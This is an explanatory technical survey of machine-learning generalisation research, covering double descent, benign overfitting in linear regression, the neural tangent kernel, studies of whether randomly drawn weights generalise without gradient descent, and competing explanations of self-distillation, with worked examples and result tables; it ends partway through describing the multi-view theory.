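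| p/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk, minimum norm | Excess risk, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5, and the minimum-norm fit has a higher excess risk than this between p/n = 0.83 and p/n = 1.25. Past the threshold at p/n = 1, its risk falls to about 3.5 near p/n = 1.8 and then slowly rises back towards 5.

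The example reproduces the peak in risk and the fall after it, but it gives no reason to prefer a large model. Risk is lowest at small p/n and doesn't fall before the peak. This is because the p inputs contain the whole signal for every p, so increasing p adds no information and only spreads the same signal over more coefficients.

Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied a model fitted to only some of the relevant inputs. The part of the signal those inputs don't capture acts as extra noise, and adding inputs reduces it. If the missing share of the signal is (1 + p/n)^(−2.5), with the same r² and σ², their formula gives an excess risk of 5 with no inputs, 4.1 at p/n = 0.3, 19 at 0.9 and 3.9 at 2.4. The risk shows a full double descent and is lowest in the over-parameterised range. In another of their models, the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each new input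 helps average out the measurement noise, and past the threshold the risk keeps falling as p grows.

In the table, the tuned ridge penalty removes the peak. The best λ here is σ²(p/n)/r², if the squared error is averaged over the examples. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate λ on examples left out of the fit, does equally well in the limit and doesn't require σ² or r². So the peak comes from fitting the noise exactly, and a modeller who regularises sensibly might never see it. In the hidden-variable model with far more inputs than examples, however, the best λ is zero, because the measurement noise in the inputs already acts like a ridge penalty.

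### When fitted noise does no harm

Test error may still be high after a second descent. Benign overfitting is a stronger property, in which the model fits noisy labels exactly yet has excess risk close to zero. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm fit has this property.

Let d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their independent directions. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues measure how evenly the remaining variance is spread with two effective ranks,

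r_k = (d_{k+1} + d_{k+2} + …)/d_{k+1}

R_k = (d_{k+1} + d_{k+2} + …)²/(d²_{k+1} + d²_{k+2} + …).

Both ranks describe the inputs, not a network's learned features, and r_k is unrelated to r². Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have equal variance, and are much smaller than that number if a few directions dominate.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant larger than 1. If k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an excess risk of

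σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

up to constant factors. If k* is not small compared with n, or there is no such k, the expected excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ². The theorem has a separate upper bound for the error in the signal, which is small when r₀, the effective rank of all the directions together, is small compared with n.

An example shows where the two noise terms come from. Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples whose inputs have 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001. The weak variances add up to 10, so the weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10. With so many weak directions, the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly at right angles. The weak parts therefore act on the strong directions like a ridge penalty with λ = 10. Each strong direction has an eigenvalue of about 1,000 in the training data, so it keeps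 1,000/1,010, or 99%, of its signal.

The model uses the weak directions to fit the noise that the strong directions leave over. This noise has a total squared size of about 1,000σ², so the weak coefficients need a squared size of about 1,000σ²/10 = 100σ². On a new example, these coefficients are multiplied by inputs of variance 0.0001, which adds only 0.01σ² to the expected squared error. This equals σ²n/R_{k*}, where k* = 10 and R_{k*} = 100,000. Estimating the 10 strong coefficients from noisy data adds σ²k*/n, which is another 0.01σ². The model has memorised every noisy label, yet the two errors together add only about 2% of the noise variance.

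With only 1,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, the total weak variance is still 10, but r₁₀ drops to 1,000, which is no larger than n. The noise now seriously harms prediction because there are just enough weak directions to fit it, as at the peak of double descent. Having infinitely many directions does not help either if each has half the variance of the one before, because r_k is then 2 for every k.

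The fit also loses most of any signal that lies in weak directions. In the original example, each weak direction has an eigenvalue of about 0.1 in the training data, so with λ = 10 the fit keeps only 1% of any true pattern there. This is why inputs of equal variance never give benign overfitting with a fixed signal. For such inputs r₀ = p, so a p large enough to make the noise harmless also puts r₀ far above n, and the fit loses the signal too, as in the last row of the table.

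The conditions for benign overfitting are strict when the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. Among variances that decay like 1/k^α times a power of a logarithm, overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor makes the sum of the variances finite. The conditions are much easier to meet in finite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that even when the original variances decay exponentially, overfitting is benign if a small, equal variance is added in each of many more than n directions and the added total is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Real data may well have small variance spread over many directions like this, but the theorem also assumes that the components of the inputs along different directions are statistically independent, which rules out many realistic features.

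### The neural tangent kernel

The link from linear regression to neural networks is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their initial values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The network can still be a very curved function of the input x, but it is now linear in the weights, with g(x) in place of the raw inputs. The NTK is the similarity K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

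In a network with one hidden layer of m units, dividing the output by √m keeps it at a moderate size. K(x, x′) is then an average over m randomly initialised units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a value that does not depend on the random draw as the network gets wider. Each weight changes the output at a rate of about 1/√m, but there are m units, so each weight needs to move only by about 1/√m for the output to change by a fixed amount. In a very wide network, training therefore barely changes the units or K, even though it changes the output.

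If the matrix K of similarities between training examples stays fixed, gradient flow on the squared error is linear, and the predictions f on those examples change at the rate K(y − f), where y is the vector of targets. The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue d decays as e^(−dt), so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, as in linear regression. If the network's output starts at zero, training ends at the minimum-norm kernel fit, which is the limit of kernel ridge regression as λ → 0.

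Bartlett and colleagues concluded that their theorem on benign overfitting does not cover even this simplified kind of network. Under reasonable assumptions about the data, the NTK's eigenvalues do decay slowly, and the number of dimensions is huge but finite, but the components of g(x) are not independent. Hastie and colleagues had more success with a related model in which a random, untrained layer computes the features. For activation functions with no linear part, such as a suitably shifted absolute value, they proved that the variance past the threshold is still σ²/(p/n − 1), and that the bias is also unchanged for randomly drawn coefficients.

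The NTK's main omission is feature learning. It fixes the similarities between inputs before the network sees any data, whereas an ordinary network changes them during training. Suppose the task is to predict the angle of a face in a photograph. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have very different pixels, and a trained network can learn to represent them as similar, which a fixed kernel cannot do. The squared-weights model showed a similar contrast between large and small starting values. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves.

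Results on benign overfitting outside linear regression remain patchy. Cao and colleagues (2022) and Kou and colleagues (2023) studied it in two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) still uses a linear model, but covers non-Gaussian inputs and norms other than the usual one. These norms matter because other optimisers and parametrisations lead to them. The paper finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian, even for the well-studied fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

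*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that benign overfitting is impossible in most practical settings for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly would only regenerate its training images. The paper also analyses a two-layer linear version in detail. Training this version reduces to training an ordinary linear model with the same dimension as the data, however wide the hidden layer is, so extra hidden units provide no new weak directions to absorb the noise.

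### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Most of the mathematics so far concerns linear models. Wilson (2025) draws on this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to argue that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of over-parameterised models are not peculiar to deep networks, and that decades-old theories already explain them.

There is strong evidence that these behaviours are not peculiar to neural networks. Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers. The polynomial fits structured data with a sensible curve, because the penalty keeps the high powers small unless the data require them, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of kernel regression, reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. It fits every label, and its test performance worsens gradually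 as more labels are wrong. Double descent goes back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

Wilson calls the common ingredient a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. To avoid overfitting, Wilson recommends keeping a flexible model and adding a preference for simple solutions, instead of the traditional approach of restricting the model, for example to polynomials of order 2. In tests on three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with the graded penalty matched or beat both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training-set size.

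The claim that old theory explains all this rests on bounds that depend on the particular function that training found. Before seeing the data, give every possible function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

where the test error is the error on the whole population. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, log(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the trained network in compressed form. The number of parameters does not appear.

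For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a gap of at most 24 percentage points between training and test error. A network that has memorised random labels must encode them, which takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. The bound therefore meets Zhang and colleagues' proposed requirement that any good measure of generalisation distinguish real labels from random ones. Such bounds can also be fairly tight in practice. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

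This largely answers the complaint that no existing theory could distinguish the two runs of the random-label experiment. It is a less complete answer to Sterkenburg and colleagues, who see no theorem linking the simplicity of a single trained model to good prediction. The bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated functions, so it is not that theorem. The proof does not use simplicity. It works because only a few functions can have large weights, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the data by luck. The bound also does not explain why networks with short descriptions can fit real data well, which depends on the data and the networks.

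*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* shares Wilson's doubts about parameter counts but places more value on puzzles such as double descent. It argues that double descent has been useful mainly because it led researchers to re-examine basic principles and develop new methods, even though practitioners rarely encounter it.

Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. The paper lists feature learning among the things that set neural networks apart, along with the ability of a single architecture to do well on very different kinds of data. It also leaves open why larger trained networks tend to compress better than smaller ones. Wilson tentatively suggests that flat solutions, whose weights can change a little without raising the training error, take up a growing share of the space of possible weights as networks get larger, so training is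 more likely to end at one.

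## Whether generalisation needs gradient descent at all, 2022–2026

Wilson's tentative suggestion that flat solutions take up more of the weight space in larger networks raises the possibility that the optimiser hardly matters. Perhaps most of the weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data, so almost any way of finding one would do. The architecture would then explain much of the generalisation that theorists credit to gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, called this idea the volume hypothesis. The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that randomly drawn weights belong to it. The hypothesis is that the settings that fit the training data and predict well have a much larger volume than those that fit it and predict badly.

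### Drawing weights until they fit

The most direct test is guess-and-check training, in which one redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. This uses no gradients, so the result cannot reflect a bias of gradient descent.

Chiang and colleagues applied the method to a small convolutional network, LeNet, with a little over 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. It could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Yet the randomly drawn networks that fit the training images predicted about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

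This comparison covered only networks with similar training losses, measured after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better, because most random fits have higher losses. They also tried larger training sets, using gradient-free methods that search near the current weights for better ones. Test accuracy was again similar, but this kind of search does not measure volume, and they did not count the result as direct support for the hypothesis.

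The training sets were tiny because the number of tries needed to guess every label correctly grows exponentially with the number of labels. A classifier that tosses a coin for each image fits 16 labels about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, 32 labels would take about 10³² tries. Random networks can fit the labels more or less often than coin tosses would, but not often enough to make an ordinary training set feasible.

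Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment with 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens, collecting 2,000 fitted networks for each method. With the original range of starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller, standard starting weights, gradient descent averaged 96.3% and guess-and-check's accuracy did not change.

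Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant does not change the classes that the network predicts, so the scale of the weights does not affect the accuracy of randomly drawn networks, but it strongly affects gradient descent. Large weights produce large outputs, and once these have the right sign, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training then practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the training images. The original experiment had therefore compared random networks with poorly trained ones. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had already fitted, it improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

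Still, guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, and the random fits got 83% without an optimiser. On this task, the architecture seems to account for more of the improvement over chance than gradient descent does.

Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Widening the network improved gradient descent but hardly affected guess-and-check, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. Chiang and colleagues had found that guess-and-check improved with width, but this depended on how they normalised the loss. The trend reversed under Peleg and Hein's normalisation. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and did not improve gradient descent, which suggests that deeper architectures have a harmful bias, at least with so few examples.

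### Networks with a narrow teacher

A network whose weights are drawn at random until it fits the training data can predict well, because more weight settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assume that a small network, called the teacher, would produce all the correct labels. Unlike the teacher in self-distillation, this one is only a way of describing the data.

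Let p be the probability that one random draw of the large network's weights computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess-and-check then needs at most about 1/p draws on average. A network with an error rate of at least ε fits n examples by luck with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Among 1/p candidates, a lucky bad one is therefore unlikely once n is well above log(1/p)/ε. The precise result is that a random fit has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

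n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε.

For example, a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output might have to copy a teacher with only five hidden units. Each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. To copy the teacher, the large network needs the right values for the 500 weights leading into five of its hidden units and for all 1,000 outgoing weights, 995 of which must be zero. The other 99,500 weights can be anything, because they lead into disconnected units. So log(1/p) is at most 1,500 × log 16, and about 42,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 95% probability. If all 101,000 weights had to be right, the same argument would give about 2.8 million examples.

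The guarantee resembles the bound that Wilson uses, with p in place of the weight P(h). In Wilson's version, someone has to decide in advance to favour functions with short descriptions, whereas here that preference comes from the architecture. But if no small network can produce the labels, p is tiny and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### When a random fit is exactly right

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that a random fit can have a test error of exactly zero. With probability 1, this happens once the number of examples reaches

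(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the set of weights equivalent to the teacher) + 1.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Each exact numerical label is an equation that the weights must satisfy, and it typically removes one dimension from the set of wrong weights that still fit the data. It removes nothing from the set of weights that compute the teacher's function, because they satisfy every equation. With enough labels, the wrong set has a lower dimension than the right one, and a random draw from the weights that fit has no chance of landing in it, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a particular line on a board. For a model with output uvx and a teacher with output x, the right weights form the curve uv = 1. The weight space has two dimensions and the curve has one, so the theorem requires two examples, although one is enough in this case.

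For the network with 1,000 hidden units and a five-unit teacher, now with continuous weights and added bias terms, the threshold is at most 1,507 examples, although the network has 102,001 parameters. For deep networks without activation functions, the threshold is one more than the teacher's parameter count, however large the student is. This second result is close to trivial, because such a network can only compute a linear function plus a constant, and with k inputs any k + 1 exact examples in general position determine that function. The teacher always has at least k + 1 parameters, so at the threshold only the correct function fits the examples.

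The theorem assumes noiseless labels, a teacher that the student can copy exactly, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. A class label restricts the weights to a region without removing a dimension. With noisy labels, the correct function usually doesn't fit the training data exactly.

Yoshida and colleagues extended the result to weights within a small distance of an exact fit, and guess-and-check results on small linear networks were consistent with the predicted threshold. Guess-and-check required too much computation for LeNet on MNIST, so their main test sampled networks by training them with Adam. Because Adam uses gradients, that test cannot show that generalisation is possible without them, although they report largely consistent results with a gradient-free search.

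### A case where gradient descent is necessary

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find low-rank solutions. The training data are measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix, each a weighted sum of that matrix's entries. The test error is the error in the directions that the measurements do not constrain.

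The first theorem by Alexander and colleagues covers activation functions that are linear or antisymmetric, such as tanh. If the tolerance for fitting the data stays fixed while the width grows, guess-and-check ends up no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so a draw that matches the measurements is no more likely to be right about anything else. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear case with suitable measurements. They believe the two results together give the first proven case in which good generalisation requires gradient descent.

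Their second theorem gives the opposite result for depth. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, a normalised random product that fits the measurements is probably close to the true matrix, and the probability that it isn't falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

Experiments on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess-and-check's performance fell to chance level as the width grew, and approached that of gradient descent as the depth grew to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, and less well with leaky ReLU.

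Both theorems depend on the set-up. The depth result covers only rank-one ground-truth matrices, which are what deep products produce anyway. The width result doesn't rule out that a tighter tolerance at each width would let guess-and-check generalise, so it doesn't contradict the theorem on exact fits. It also relies on inputs with nothing in common, because the proof treats each column of the matrix as the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Two images of a seven have something in common, and even a very wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, which is probably why random fits on MNIST held steady as Peleg and Hein widened the network.

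### "Deep lifts"

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* returned to the argument that generalisation comes from the architecture. The "dumbest optimizer" of its subtitle draws uniformly from all weight settings that keep each weight between −M and M and fit every training label to within a tolerance τ. This is an idealised guess-and-check that nobody could run on a realistic network, and the paper's main text contains no experiments.

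The theorem extends the narrow-teacher result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d can approximate the true function to within τ/2, and that the random fit has width W and depth D. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random fit is off by more than τ is at most of order

wdWD/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

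With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang construct a set of approximate copies, the "deep lifts". Some units of the large network have weights within a narrow interval around those of the small one. The others stay inactive because they have strongly negative biases and near-zero incoming weights from the copying units, so their outgoing weights can take any value. This makes the volume of the deep lifts large enough to outweigh the bad fits, whose expected volume shrinks exponentially with n.

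For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem therefore guarantees generalisation from far fewer examples than weights. But the bound grows in proportion to W, so it cannot explain why widening a trained network usually improves its predictions. With a fixed number of measurements, the bound soon becomes vacuous as W grows, so it is consistent with the failure of wide random factorisations.

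Madhow and Wang also allow wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is of order Wε at best. With W = 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The guarantee also requires the network's depth to grow with the number of examples. It does little to explain why the residual networks of Nakkiran and colleagues predicted well despite fitting wrong labels.

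### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to compare typical random fits with gradient descent on up to 600 images in ten classes, using networks whose weights are each +1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The researchers calculated how many networks have each combination from the corrections needed to even out the visits. The longest run took 645 hours.

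The table gives test accuracies for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Data set | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Errors of random fit relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 times |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 times |
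| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 times |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in percentage points shrinks as the training set grows. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used a method from molecular simulation to estimate volumes on larger training sets. In many of their tests, typical fits matched or beat carefully tuned gradient descent. In 2022, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* had reported a similar advantage for typical fits of small networks.

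The trend is less clear than this conclusion suggests. On MNIST, the ratio of the random fit's errors to gradient descent's rose. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap in percentage points shrank in five of six comparisons with full-batch gradient descent, but in only three of six with mini-batch gradient descent. 600 images is about 1% of MNIST's training set, so any extrapolation to a network of practical size is speculative.

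### Can the two biases be separated?

The volume that guess-and-check measures depends on how the model is parameterised, so the method does not isolate the architecture as it appears to. In the earlier example with one training point, 2β₁ + β₂ must equal 5. If both coefficients are drawn uniformly between 0 and 9 and only the draws that fit almost exactly are kept, a single input supplies more than 90% of the prediction in 20% of them. If each coefficient is instead written as a square, β = u², with each u drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, the possible coefficients are the same, but the share of these nearly sparse fits rises to 41%.

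The squared parametrisation therefore favours sparse fits even without an optimiser. But random draws rely on the second input as often as on the first, whereas gradient descent initialised near zero relies almost entirely on the first. One can separate the parametrisation's bias from the optimiser's here, but only after choosing a parametrisation and a distribution for the draws. Gradient descent finds the sparse solution only with the squared parametrisation, so part of its apparent bias comes from the architecture.

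## Self-distillation in deep networks: experiments and explanations, 2018–2022

In self-distillation, the student and teacher differ only in their random starting weights and their training targets, so a consistent improvement must come from training on the teacher's predictions instead of the labels. Researchers proposed several explanations, disagreeing mainly about whether these predictions reduce overfitting or help the student learn features that it would not learn from the labels alone.

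### Born-Again Networks

Furlanello and colleagues called their students Born-Again Networks. They trained a network on the labels until it converged, then trained an identical network from new random weights with the same schedule. In most of the image experiments they used pure self-distillation, with the teacher's class probabilities as the targets.

Their main results are for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. The networks were DenseNets, convolutional networks in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. The table gives test error.

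| Network | Parameters | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 6.3 million | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.50% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | – |

The first round lowered every network's error by between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. Later rounds helped less consistently. Furlanello and colleagues also trained a second set of round-1 students that differed from the first only in their random seeds. For three of the networks, the two students' errors differed by at most 0.13 points. For the smallest network, the second student's error was 16.95%, compared with 17.61% for the first, a difference as large as the gain from the first round.

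The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where five of eight students improved on their teachers and three did slightly worse. Self-distillation also improved two language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, but only when the students learned from the labels as well as the teacher. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the image and language results differed because the image teachers generally classified all the training images correctly, whereas the language models were far from fitting their training text.

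### Reweighting the examples

Hinton and colleagues had attributed the benefit of distillation to "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities that a teacher gives to the wrong classes. For a photograph of a car, a teacher may give "truck" a much higher probability than "cat", information that the label lacks. Furlanello and colleagues considered a simpler explanation.

Let q be the student's probability for the correct class and p the teacher's. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for that class is q − 1 if the student learns from the label and q − p if it learns from the teacher. Early in training q is close to zero, so the two slopes are about −1 and −p. For an ambiguous photograph with p = 0.4, the slope is therefore only about 0.4 times as large with the teacher as with the label. Self-distillation might work simply by reducing the influence of ambiguous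 examples, a form of importance weighting.

The resemblance to weighting fades as training continues. Once q reaches 0.5 on the ambiguous photograph, the teacher's target pulls it back towards 0.4, whereas a smaller weight on the label could only make q rise more slowly.

Furlanello and colleagues tested the idea with two controls. In the first, students learned from the labels, with each example weighted by the highest probability in the teacher's prediction. In the second, students learned from the teacher's predictions, but the team kept only the highest probability in place and shuffled the rest among the other classes. Shuffling preserves the teacher's confidence but removes the information about which classes look alike. The table gives test error on CIFAR-100.

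| Network | Teacher | Ordinary student | Labels weighted by confidence | Shuffled predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.42% | 17.43% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 17.16% | 16.84% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 17.12% | 16.34% |

On average, ordinary students improved on their teachers by 1.0 percentage points, students with weighted labels by 0.1 and students with shuffled predictions by 0.4. Importance weighting therefore explains little of the gain. More than half of it seems to depend on which wrong classes the teacher assigns probability to, and some of the rest comes from the targets simply being softer. These shares are rough because one student's results varied considerably with its random seed.

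### Softer labels for each example

Label smoothing, an older regulariser, makes every target less certain. For example, it might lower the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.85 and spread the remaining 0.15 evenly over the other classes. A teacher's predictions are also less certain than the labels, so self-distillation could be a form of label smoothing that takes more computation.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argued that the amount of smoothing has to vary from one example to the next. They ran ten rounds of pure self-distillation on CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34). Test accuracy generally rose over the rounds. The teachers' predictions on the training images became less certain on average, and the probability of the correct class varied more between images. Zhang and Sabuncu call this variation confidence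 diversity.

Next they tried to get the same changes in a single round by raising the temperature T, which divides the teacher's class scores before they become probabilities. Suppose a teacher for ten classes gives the correct class a score of 10, a similar class 5 and the others 0. At T = 1, the correct class gets a probability of 99.3%, the similar class 0.7% and the others almost nothing. At T = 2.5, the correct class gets 78%, the similar class 11% and each of the others 1.4%. One round with a suitable temperature improved the student much more than ten rounds at T = 1. Above T = 2.5, the predictions kept getting less certain, but confidence diversity and the student's accuracy stopped rising.

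Zhang and Sabuncu gave self-distillation a Bayesian interpretation. The true class probabilities of each image are unknown, and its label is a single observation drawn from them. A prior adds imaginary observations. If the prior adds a quarter of an observation, divided among the classes according to the teacher's prediction, the best estimate is (label + 0.25 × teacher's prediction)/1.25, which is the target for self-distillation with a mixing weight of 0.2. Dividing the quarter evenly among the classes gives ordinary label smoothing. In this interpretation, self-distillation differs from label smoothing only in having a separate prior for each image.

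To compare self-distillation fairly with uniform label smoothing, they chose the temperature so that the average target for the correct class was about 0.85 in both. Self-distillation was more accurate in every test, across three image data sets and two architectures. They also tried a method without a separate teacher, which drew random amounts of smoothing and gave the largest to the images on which a running average of the network was least confident. This method beat uniform smoothing in all but one test, even though it also spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. Assigning the same random amounts without regard to confidence worked less well.

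Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, also found uniform smoothing inadequate. When student and teacher used the same number of CIFAR-100 images, label smoothing added 0.5 percentage points to an accuracy of 74.4%, and distillation added 2.1. When the student had only a tenth of the images, its accuracy with labels was 35.4%; smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. The second comparison is less relevant to self-distillation because the teacher had more data than the student. Both results are consistent with Zhang and Sabuncu's prediction that uniform smoothing would fall short.

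If self-distillation is a regulariser, it should help less when overfitting is less of a problem. Zhang and Sabuncu found that its benefit shrank on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew, and on CIFAR-100 as they increased the weight decay. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) nevertheless rejects regularisation as an explanation of distillation in general, because distillation can make a student's predictions more certain, whereas label smoothing makes them less certain. That argument counts against a regulariser that only lowers confidence, but less so against one that favours smoother functions or stronger patterns, which need not make every prediction less certain.

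### Early stopping

An over-parameterised teacher trained long enough on the labels reproduces them, so its predictions on the training images add no information beyond the labels. Dong, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) that a teacher must stop training before that point to be useful. In practice most teachers do, because a teacher can classify every training image correctly well before its probabilities reach 0 and 1.

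One explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel, under which a network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. If the patterns with small eigenvalues are mostly noise, a teacher whose training is stopped early makes predictions that are less noisy than the labels.

Dong and colleagues tested how long to train a teacher on CIFAR-100, using a 28-layer teacher and a much smaller five-layer student. They stopped the teacher after 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 epochs. The teacher showed no sign of overfitting, but stopping it at epoch 80 produced the best student. The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the most useful one, at least when the student is smaller.

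Early stopping explains why a teacher's predictions can be better targets than the labels, but it doesn't fully explain why a student would outperform its teacher. With a fixed kernel and outputs that start at zero, a student trained to convergence on the predictions of a stopped teacher learns exactly the same function. The student must also stop early to differ from its teacher. If the teacher stopped after learning half of a weak pattern, a student that stopped at the same point would learn half of what the teacher learned, or a quarter of the pattern. This helps only if the teacher stopped too late. Dong and colleagues themselves argue that distillation can do more than early stopping, and they propose a method for handling wrong labels that feeds a network's current predictions back into its targets during a single training run.

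The early-stopping and label-smoothing explanations are compatible. A network whose training is stopped early makes less certain predictions, and it is usually least certain about the images that are hardest to fit. Zhang and Sabuncu treat the success of early-stopped teachers as support for their label-smoothing explanation.

### The multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed a different kind of explanation, in which the student learns features that its teacher lacks. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows. Most photographs of cars show several of these, but one taken from the front may show no wheels.

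In their simplest example, each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Let μ be the share of images that show only one feature of their class, here 20%.

A network learns one of the features faster, say wheels, because of its random starting weights. It soon classifies 90% of the car images correctly, and these then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% show only headlights. They are too few for the network to learn a new feature from, so it memorises them by their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but the network fails on new images of cars without visible wheels, so its test error is 10%, or half of μ. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a two-layer convolutional network trained on data of this kind has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.

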